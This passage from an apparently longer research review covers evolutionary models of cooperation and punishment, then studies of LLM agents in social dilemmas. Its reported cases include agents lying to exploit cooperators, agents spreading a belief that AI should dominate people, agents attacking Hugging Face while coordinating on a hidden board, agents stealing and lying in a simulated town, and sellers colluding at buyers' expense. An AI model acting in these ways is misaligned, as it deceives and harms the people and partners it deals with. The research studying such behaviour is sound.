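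In a group of ten agents playing the same game as before, one tit-for-tat player among nine constant defectors earns 9 points on average, while the defectors earn 10.4. If chance produces a second tit-for-tat player, the two earn 11.3 each and the remaining defectors 10.9, so selection favours cooperation from then on. If success is proportional to points, Nowak and colleagues' formula gives the lone tit-for-tat player a 17% chance of taking over, compared with 10% if neither strategy had an advantage. A lone defector among nine tit-for-tat players has a 0.7% chance.

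Nowak and colleagues also found that, in large populations where the game only slightly influences who gets copied, a single newcomer has a better-than-neutral chance of taking over if its invasion barrier is below one third. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat meets that condition when games last more than three rounds on average. When the game has a strong influence, a lone reciprocator again finds it hard to invade a very large population, because it needs a long run of luck before reciprocators are common enough to reach the barrier. Very small populations are also hard to invade, because helping one of only two or three competitors is a serious handicap.

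Cooperators can be more likely to take over a population of defectors than they would be by chance alone, even when that population passes the usual test of stability, which is that a rare cooperator earns less than the defectors do. This is encouraging for cooperation, but the result comes from a contest between only two strategies.

### Cooperators who never check

Suppose some members cooperate whatever their partner does. As long as everybody cooperates, these members earn 30 points a game, the same as tit-for-tat players, so selection favors neither type and their numbers drift at random. A defector earns 5 points in every round against an unconditional cooperator, or 50 in an average game, but only 14 against a tit-for-tat player. It therefore earns more than the residents' 30 once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, about 44%. The cooperation rate stays at 100%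 until the first defector appears, so it does not reveal this vulnerability.

García and Traulsen simulated these three strategies in a population of 20 with rare random changes of strategy. The population spent long periods in full cooperation, drifting between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, until defectors could invade. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) also found cycles through all three strategies. In that model, tit-for-tat scores slightly lower because of its complexity, so unconditional cooperators can replace it without relying on chance.

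Cooperation can recover after a wave of defection. Defectors do best against unconditional cooperators and eventually eliminate them. If tit-for-tat players still make up more than 6% of the population when only they and the defectors are left, the tit-for-tat players recover.

García and Traulsen point out that this set of three strategies is biased towards cooperation, since two of the three are cooperative. When they included every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move, cooperation still evolved, but at a noticeably lower level.

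### Mistakes and forgiveness

Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that a single slip makes two players take turns defecting. In an endless game with occasional slips, they spend equal time in mutual cooperation, mutual defection and each of the two outcomes where only one player defects, averaging (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round. This average doesn't depend on how rare slips are, because the strategy has no way to restore cooperation. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that even arbitrarily rare slips make tit-for-tat do drastically worse. The problem takes time to develop, though. If 1% of moves go wrong, about four in five pairs finish a ten-round game without a slip.

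Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity, but not enough to invite exploitation. The usual version is generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *q*. More forgiveness ends quarrels sooner, so the best *q* is the largest that still makes defection unprofitable.

A player who defects once against a generous partner and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 points instead of 3 for the defection, a gain of 2. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the player then gets 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3(1 − *q*). Gain and loss are equal at *q* = 1/3. Permanent defection would bring 1 + 4*q* points a round, which stays below 3 as long as *q* is below 1/2, so the one-off defection sets the upper limit on *q*. Generous tit-for-tat therefore forgives one defection in three. *Reactive Strategies*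 (2014) gives the same value for the strategy expected to win in a noisy environment.

With this rule, an accidental defection leads to an average of two more before cooperation resumes. At 1% noise, two generous players average 2.97 points a round in the long run, close to the 3 they would get without errors.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), which studies learning agents, measures how strongly a player reciprocates as its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after its partner defects. Tit-for-tat scores 1 and generous tit-for-tat 2/3. Unconditional cooperators and permanent defectors both score 0, so a high rate of cooperation does not indicate how well a player can defend itself.

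Forgiveness makes a cooperative population easier for defectors to invade. In the game with a 0.9 chance of another round, a permanent defector earns 26 points against a player who forgives one defection in three, and the forgiving player earns 6. The invasion barrier, which is the share of reciprocators needed for them to out-earn defectors, rises from 6% with strict reciprocators to 50% with forgiving ones. The one-in-three limit on forgiveness is slightly too generous here, because the game may end before the partner retaliates. The limit falls to about 26%, and at that level the barrier is one third. A forgiving population can still fend off a few defectors, but far fewer than strict reciprocators could if nobody made mistakes.

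Players can avoid some of this by remembering more than their partner's last move. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations in which players took turns and sometimes made errors. A strategy that retaliates but then returns to cooperation made up more than half of the cooperative population in every scenario. Grim, which never forgives, always ended up defecting permanently because its partner eventually made a mistake.

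### Why groups are harder than pairs

Tit-for-tat works in pairs because refusing to cooperate hurts only the partner who defected. In a public goods game, a contributor cannot withhold the benefit from one free rider alone, so anyone who stops contributing also reduces each other contributor's payoff by 8 tokens.

The effect on the barrier is large. Suppose groups of four form at random and play the earlier public goods game for ten rounds. Conditional cooperators follow Ben's strict rule and stop unless all three others contributed in the last round. Four such players earn 320 tokens each. In a group with even one free rider, everybody stops after the first round, and a conditional cooperator ends up with 12 tokens fewer than it would have had by free riding from the start. Being conditional pays only if all three others are conditional too, and then it pays 96 tokens more than free riding.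 If conditional cooperators make up a share *p* of the population, the chance of three such partners is *p*³, so they do better when

96*p*³ > 12(1 − *p*³), which means *p* > 48%.

In a two-player game with the same stakes, the barrier would be 11%.

A more tolerant rule lets free riders invade however rare they are. If the contributors carry on despite one free rider, that free rider earns 440 tokens over the game, while members of a fully cooperative group earn 320 each. A strict rule prevents this invasion, but one slip by any of the group's four members ends cooperation for all of them. Generous tit-for-tat doesn't easily solve this problem, because forgiving an honest mistake also means forgiving the free rider in the same group.

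### Who keeps paying for punishment?

Punishment avoids this difficulty because it can target one member, but it can erode slowly, as tit-for-tat does. Suppose every contributor also assigns 2 deduction points to each free rider. While nobody free rides, contributors who would never punish, called second-order free riders, earn the same 32 tokens as the rest, so their share can grow by drift. If a share *z* of contributors would punish, a lone free rider gains 12 tokens and expects to lose 18*z*, so free riding is profitable once *z* falls below two thirds. When free riders then appear, only the punishers bear the cost of punishing them, so selection removes punishers when the group needs them.

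Cooperation is even harder to establish when everyone starts as a free rider. A lone punisher in a group with three free riders contributes 20 tokens, gets 8 back and spends 6 on punishing the others. She ends up with 2 tokens, while free riders in other groups keep 20.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation, even though second-order free riding makes punishment alone appear insufficient in standard analyses. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) offer a different solution to the problem of getting started, which is to let people stay out of the game. A "loner" takes a fixed payoff that is better than what everyone gets when all defect, but worse than when all cooperate. Without punishment, the population cycles as defectors invade cooperators, loners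 invade defectors, and cooperators invade loners. Each time cooperators return, some of them may happen to be punishers, and the cycle then stops because defectors can no longer invade.

### What happens when defectors punish too?

In that model, only cooperators could punish, and only defectors could be punished. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed both restrictions in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. Each player could cooperate, defect or stay out as a loner, and could punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and loners, which makes 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run outcome of a Moran process for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, with 100 players, groups of five and new strategies appearing very rarely.

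| Punishment allowed | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only cooperators punishing defectors | 87% |
| Anyone punishing anyone | 34% |

Punishment lost all its benefit because it protects any type that uses it. Cooperators who punish defectors stop defectors from taking over, but loners who punish cooperators stop cooperators just as well, and defectors who punish loners stop loners. The population can therefore settle on any of the three types instead of cycling among them. On average, about 40% of the population punished cooperators and 41% punished defectors. Everyone would be better off without punishment, but any type that stopped punishing would lose its protection.

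Most of the antisocial punishment in this model came from loners. This makes the model an odd fit for the experiments in cities where free riders punished contributors, since nobody in those experiments could opt out. Rand and Nowak suggest that people may bring habits from optional situations into compulsory ones, and in their own online experiment, people who had opted out of one game did punish high contributors more in the next. Cooperation did even worse in the compulsory version of the model. With all punishment strategies allowed, selection never favoured cooperation over defection, and defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type.

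García and Traulsen compare three versions of the optional game and find that the collapse depends on whether loners are involved in punishment. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, nine strategies remain, and under strong selection cooperation returns to the level of the original model, even though defectors may still punish cooperators. They give the example of a group hunt, where someone who stayed at home cannot see who did their share and so has no basis for punishing anyone. A modeller has to justify the choice of version from the facts of the situation being modelled.

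Punishment also protects cooperation only when new strategies are rare. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, by Hauser, Nowak and Rand, models populations in which players often switch to a random strategy. This switching keeps producing players who punish defectors, which earlier work had found helps cooperation, but it produces players who punish cooperators just as often, and the two effects cancel out. In the limit of constant switching, the condition for cooperation was exactly the same with full punishment as with none. When loners (players who opt out) could not be punished, punishment reduced cooperation because it fell only on those who took part.

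Other models give mixed results. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, examined populations divided into groups. According to Hauser and colleagues' summary, antisocial punishment made punishment much less effective at promoting cooperation in these populations. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, found that coordinated punishment can emerge from individual interactions, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, reports a more hopeful result from a model that treats the means of punishment as a public resource in a second game after the first. Prosocial punishment evolves in this model without an opt-out or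 any of the other usual aids to cooperation.

For AI agents, deciding which strategies to consider is a practical problem as well as a modelling choice. García and Traulsen note that cooperation is fairly easy to stabilise if one knows every strategy that might invade, but that the inner workings of commercial agents are unlikely to become fully transparent. A designer who tests an agent only against free riders that never punish may repeat the mistake of the early models.

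### Neighbours instead of strangers

All the punishment models with figures above draw their groups at random from the whole population. A 2010 model by Rand and others instead placed players on a grid, where they interacted only with their neighbours. Hauser and colleagues report that antisocial punishment prevented cooperators from invading a population of defectors in this model too.

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, reached the opposite conclusion with a public goods game on a much larger grid. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. Players are cooperators who never punish, defectors who never punish, cooperators who punish defectors, or defectors who punish cooperators. Both kinds of punishment cost the same and do the same damage.

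When contributions were multiplied by 3.8, clusters of cooperators could survive without punishment, and antisocial punishers almost never became established. At a multiplier of 3.0, cooperators needed punishment to survive. If the population contained only cooperators who punished and defectors who punished, the defectors always won. Adding defectors who never punished could reverse this result.

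The reason is that antisocial punishment has its own second-order free riders, the plain defectors who don't punish anyone. Punishing cooperators punish both kinds of defector near their cluster, but only the antisocial punishers also bear the cost of punishing back. In a group with two cooperators and a punishment cost of 0.36, an antisocial punisher earns 0.18 less than a plain defector. Plain defectors therefore spread into the areas held by antisocial punishers. The punishing cooperators follow, because they can beat plain defectors, although they would have lost to antisocial punishers in a direct contest. A thin layer of plain defectors protects the cluster from antisocial punishers as it grows, and once the antisocial punishers are gone, the cooperators replace that layer too.

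In one run on a grid of 640,000 players, nearly all the cooperators died out at first, but a single surviving cluster then grew until punishing cooperators filled the whole grid. On a small grid, that cluster would probably have vanished by chance. Szolnoki and Perc attribute the 2010 result to this effect and to sensitivity to the starting mix. They also tried a rule for replacing players like the one used in 2010, and this did not change the outcome on their large grid.

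This protection works only if punishers give up a fairly large amount relative to the damage they do. If they give up too little, antisocial punishers either coexist with the other two types in an endless cycle or take over. If they give up too much, cooperators can't sustain punishment either, and defectors take over.

Szolnoki and Perc stress that the effect disappears when everyone can meet everyone. It requires each player to have a limited number of lasting connections, whatever the exact shape of the network. A team of agents that works with the same few partners for months might meet this condition, but assistants that share a service with whoever is online do not.

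## What happens when less cooperative AI models join a cooperative group?

When a free rider joins a cooperative group, the others can either stop contributing or keep contributing and earn less than the newcomer. Researchers have only recently begun to test which happens when AI agents run on different models. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, found many experiments with copies of a single model but little research on how different models interact.

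### Mixing GPT-4o and o1

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), an early test, mixed two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, in groups of four. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In each round, every agent received 100 points and either contributed all of them or kept them. The program doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four agents.

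| Free riders in the group | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | – |
| 1 | 150 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 | – | 100 |

An agent earns 50 more points in a round by keeping its points than by contributing them, whatever the others do, but a group of contributors earns twice as much as a group of free riders.

Li and Shirado ran 100 ten-round games for each of the five possible mixes. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be. After each round they learned how many of the others had contributed.

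Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to be the four members' combined gain over what they would have had if nobody had ever contributed, which can be at most 4,000. If so, GPT-4o agents contributed 98% of the time and o1 agents 18.5%, which agrees with the rate of about 20% that Li and Shirado report for o1. Including the 4,000 points that the agents would have had anyway, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740, so the o1 groups ended up with about 40% fewer points.

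In mixed groups, earnings fell with every additional o1 agent. Groups with two agents of each model began with a cooperation rate of 57.5%, because GPT-4o contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%. By the end, the rate was below 50%. Most of the loss compared with an all-GPT-4o group therefore came from replacing two GPT-4o agents with o1 agents. The further drop came from the agents' reactions to each other. GPT-4o contributed less and less over the rounds, and its contributions fell faster when it played with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more when playing with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline.

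The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds. With two contributors in the group, a free rider gets 200 points and each contributor gets 100. But every member of a fully cooperative group also earns 200, so the free rider earns no more than a member of an all-GPT-4o group, and it earns less as its partners stop contributing. An owner who only compares agents within the same group would still choose o1. This matters where owners copy whichever agent earns most.

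### Does reasoning make a model selfish?

Li and Shirado suspected that reasoning was the cause, since people in some experiments also cooperate less when they take time to think. They had five families of models play single-round games, 100 times each, with and without reasoning. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In the dictator game, a player decided how many of 100 points to give away.

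| Model, without → with reasoning | Contributed in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 64 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41 → 32 |

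Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all five model families. It generally collapsed, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 trials when reasoning. Reasoning did make Claude less generous in the dictator game, where giving brings nothing in return. Models don't always cooperate without reasoning either, as DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even when it wasn't reasoning.

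GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason. When it had to write out 15 steps before deciding, it contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96%. When they asked it to reflect on its first answer and respond again, the rate fell by 58%. The reflection test is weaker evidence, since a model may change its answer simply because someone asks it to reconsider. The written steps were not neutral either, as one five-step list by GPT-4o ended with taking account of uncertainty and ensuring self-interest.

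Among newer models, more reasoning does not always mean less cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten games that measure cooperation, which include prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Affonso tested two of the models both with and without reasoning, and their cooperation rates barely differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one version and 39.8% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

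The company that made a model doesn't reliably predict how cooperative it will be, though, because cooperation can change between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An owner who updates an agent to the next version of its model can therefore turn a cooperative group member into a free rider, even with the same instructions.

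Affonso's highest and lowest cooperation rates are not fully comparable, because a conditional cooperator's rate depends on its partners. Opus 4.6 and eight other large models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per setting, whereas the 16 mostly cheaper models also played one another. A more useful measure is how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected.

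| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash play much like tit-for-tat. If either met GPT-5 Nano, it would probably lose the first round and then defect too, so GPT-5 Nano would gain little. By contrast, LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperates more with partners who have just defected, which rewards them for defecting.

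The models that reciprocate forgive much less than generous tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in three. If two agents always answered cooperation with cooperation but forgave only 4.5% of defections, a single slip would lead to about 21 more defections on average, compared with two under generous tit-for-tat. The models may forgive an isolated slip more readily than these figures suggest, since some of their opponents defected in every round.

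Affonso's matches between different models had only two players, so they do not show how a group of four would respond to one GPT-5 Nano. Willis and colleagues did study groups, using three small models, but the less cooperative members differed from the rest in their instructions, not in the underlying model. As the share of Selfish programs in a group grew, earnings collapsed for all three models, but at different rates. Gemini's groups held up best in the public goods game, while Claude's did best in a collective-risk game, where members must jointly contribute enough to avoid a likely loss. In a game about a shared stock, Gemini's programs coped well in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. A model that withstands free riders in one game or group size may therefore not do so in another.

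### What messages change

In most of these games, agents could only see each other's moves. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, let agents also send messages. All their agents ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small model, and differed only in a short instruction. Neutral agents tried to maximise their own payoff. Benevolent agents cared about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and did not want to deceive, but would defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents cared more about their own payoff and could mislead others if they thought it would help.

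Pairs of agents first played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and noise reversed one move in ten. Each pairing played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence per round.

In one game without messages, cooperation between two neutral agents broke down after one defected in round 6 to probe the other. One then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Across all games, messages raised neutral agents' chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

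This worked because the honest agents' promises reliably predicted what they would do. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none. Deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs, and their partners soon stopped trusting them, so both sides ended up defecting.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues give one table of average points per round but do not say whether it comes from the silent games or the games with messages.

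| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive agent earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent agent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

In these figures, benevolent agents earn the most against every type of partner, so they would take over a population in which higher earners spread. Tirapongprasert and colleagues calculated the same outcome for games with messages, where a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resampled data sets and deceivers died out. In silent games, a neutral population was stable in 86% of the data sets and a deceptive one in 26%.

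The disappearance of the deceivers was calculated from average earnings, not observed in a real population of agents. The calculation is convincing, because a lone deceiver among neutral agents earns 1.69 points a round while the neutral agents earn 2.33 from one another. The success of the benevolent agents is less certain. Among neutral partners they earned 2.34 points a round to the neutral agents' 2.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a population made up only of benevolent agents would earn just 1.90. The benevolent agents also cooperated in only 33% of rounds with messages and 28% without, and played a harsh version of tit-for-tat, perhaps because they were instructed to defend their score.

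### Why a deceiver does better in a group

The same messages had a very different effect in a public goods game about looking after a shared resource. In each of 30 rounds, four agents chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up waste. Harvesters split the apples equally and cleaners got nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round, each cleaner removed 4, and too much waste reduced the apple supply. Two cleaners per round were enough to keep waste from growing, but each agent earned more in that round by harvesting.

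Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one newcomer among three residents of another type and recorded the average number of apples per round.

| Newcomer and residents | Newcomer, in silence | Each resident, in silence | Newcomer, with messages | Each resident, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
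| Neutral among benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |
| Benevolent among neutral | 2.03 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| Benevolent among deceptive | 1.86 | 2.64 | 0.79 | 3.32 |

Messages nearly doubled the earnings of a deceiver among three benevolent agents and reduced each benevolent agent's earnings by about a third. Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent agents responded by cleaning more, in 71% to 78% of rounds instead of 62% to 63%, and the deceiver collected the extra apples.

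When benevolent agents did not exchange messages, a neutral newcomer earned 4.03 apples a round, even more than a deceiver did. When they did exchange messages, the neutral newcomer earned only 1.50, less than the residents. Communication therefore protected the group against a selfish but honest newcomer, but made it more vulnerable to one that lied.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games to whether a cooperator can withhold a benefit from one particular partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that no longer trusts its partner can stop cooperating, and the liar then loses its easy points. In the cleaning game, an agent that stops cleaning reduces the apple supply for everyone, including the other cleaners. The liar therefore loses little by lying as long as the others would rather keep cleaning than let the apples run out.

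This is the same difficulty that makes tit-for-tat work worse in groups than in pairs, and it is probably a large part of the answer. But the experiment does not isolate it, because the two games also differ in the number of players and in whether messages go to one opponent or to everybody. The cleaning game also needs only two cleaners, so free riding does not always shrink the total. With messages, three benevolent agents and a deceiver collected 11.27 apples a round, while three benevolent agents and a neutral agent collected only 8.67, because the honest agents cleaned more than necessary and left apples unpicked. A better test would keep the cleaning game as it is but allow residents to exclude a known liar from the harvest.

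### Can free riding spread by example?

GPT-4o agents that contribute less after meeting o1 may just be protecting their own earnings. A free rider would have a more lasting effect if others copied it and kept free riding in new groups.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a well-known human experiment in which everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They used a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and an uneven network of 604 agents with between 2 and 16 neighbours. The main runs used Meta's Llama 4, which came closest of nine models to the human results. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, averaging 29% on the grid, compared with 37% among people. The pattern was similar when they replaced a fifth of the agents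 with players that chose at random.

The replacements played at random, so they cooperated about half the time, more often than the Llama agents did. The result therefore does not show that the network can withstand free riders. Players that never cooperate would make a better test.

The experiment casts doubt on whether lasting connections would protect cooperation, as they did in the theory by allowing clusters of cooperators to survive. On both networks, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more when they kept the same neighbours than when their neighbours changed every round. With fixed neighbours, the Llama agents cooperated 5 points more on the grid but 5 points less on the uneven network.

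AI agents can also pass on ideas in words, including excuses for free riding. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that beliefs spread further among agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also connected to one another, than in random networks. This pattern is typical of ideas that are adopted only with support from several neighbours. If excuses for free riding spread this way, one free rider would convert few others, but several in the same close-knit team could convert the rest.

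Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tried to make ideas as contagious as possible. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief and the urge to spread it. Another model had improved the wording of this prompt over several generations. The agent could influence the others only through messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

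Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted a belief when it had to pass through an intermediary. Agents without a task of their own were more susceptible, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

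In a mixed group, the model that an agent runs on may therefore determine whether it passes on a harmful idea. The risk looks easy to reduce so far, and Anderson reads the study the same way in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation. He adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in real groups of agents. Agents might also accept an excuse such as "everyone else takes more than their share" more readily than a call for AI supremacy, but Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test such an excuse.

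Anderson describes a real incident in which an agent did refer to what others were doing. During security tests, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a hidden message board. One agent's written reasoning included "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. The board may have encouraged agents that were already misbehaving rather than spreading misbehavior to others, since Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

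### A simulated town with four models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more time and freedom to influence one another. They ran five simulated towns with ten agents each, for up to 15 days. Agents had to maintain their energy to survive, and they could talk, trade and pass laws. They could also punch one another, steal and burn down buildings. The towns prohibited those last three actions, but nobody enforced the rules. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

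| Model | Survivors in its own town | Agents in the mixed town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Only three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Five of the ten ran on Claude or Gemini, and every agent on those models had survived in towns where all the agents ran on the same model. Those results would suggest at least five survivors in the mixed town.

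Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the group around it, and that the group can make it better or worse. The evidence for improvement is much stronger. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as they did among themselves. The claim that Claude was corrupted is based on only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

Claude's record was also worse than the table suggests, because these violations do not include lying. In the all-Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which an agent begged for credits, the town's currency, by falsely claiming to have none. This is a way of free riding on other agents' generosity. In the mixed town, Gemini agents committed 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions and Claude agents committed none.

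Gemini agents may have done at least as much harm in the mixed town as in the all-Gemini town, even though their rate of violations was lower. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) reports 683 crimes in the all-Gemini town, or about 68 per agent. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town averaged 73 each. They committed fewer violations per action because they took more actions.

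That average doesn't show how much agents on the same model differed. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and the third committed three. Violations rose quickly at first and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could be a sign of growing restraint. By the end, seven of the ten agents were dead, so there were also fewer left to commit violations.

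These comparisons rest on one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the general outcome was consistent, but they give figures for only one run. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with only Grok agents and found large differences between runs with identical rules. In one of their studies, a single agent committed 86% to 100% of all crimes, which they attribute to its prompt. Each character in the mixed town ran on only one model, so a prompt that encouraged crime could make that character's model look more violent than it is.

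### When identical agents fail together

Copies of one cooperative model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so a group of them may not be the safest, even though the results for GPT-4o and Claude might suggest it is. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their earnings. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, so it is unclear how often this happened or how much the agents lost.

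This pattern could arise when agents know which round is last, as they did in Affonso's ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. If every member of a group behaved like Gemini 3 Pro, cooperation would disappear in a single round.

Similarity between agents matters because it can make them all defect at once. If each of four agents has a 10% chance of defecting in a round and they decide independently, all four defect together in one round out of 10,000. If they always decide alike, this happens in one round out of ten. Each agent defects 10% of the time in both cases, so testing agents individually would not reveal the difference. A group that needs at least one member to contribute in every round would rarely fail if its members decided independently,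 but would soon fail if they always decided alike.

Similar agents can also exhaust a shared resource even when no free rider sets an example. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

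Acting alike sometimes helps the agents and hurts everyone else. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, and they cooperated successfully at the buyers' expense. They agreed on minimum prices by round three when they could talk privately, and matched one another's prices through the public listings when they couldn't.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and probably different models. A mixed group is less likely to fail all at once, but more likely to contain a free rider. Using one model does not guarantee cooperation either, as agents on the same model sabotaged one another when Anthropic gave them conflicting goals. Anderson recommends that a monitor always run on a different model from the agents it monitors, ideally one from a different family, so that whatever makes the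 agents go wrong is less likely to affect the monitor too.

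## Does selection by success favour cooperative or selfish AI agents?

In most of those experiments, an agent that earned little stayed in its group. In a market, its owner would replace it, and whether the replacement cooperates depends on which kind of agent has been earning more. In experiments that simulate this process, cooperative strategies usually take over when agents play in pairs for many rounds, but selfish ones do when agents play anonymously in large groups.

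### How a simulated takeover works

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, devised the method for pairs. (Willis also led the 2026 study of hundreds of agents, which adapts it to groups.) It has four steps:

1. A model writes strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain words. It writes 25 for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral.
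2. GPT-4o turns every strategy into a short program.
3. Twelve players, each with one attitude, all play one another in pairs for 1,000 rounds. For each match, a player draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random.
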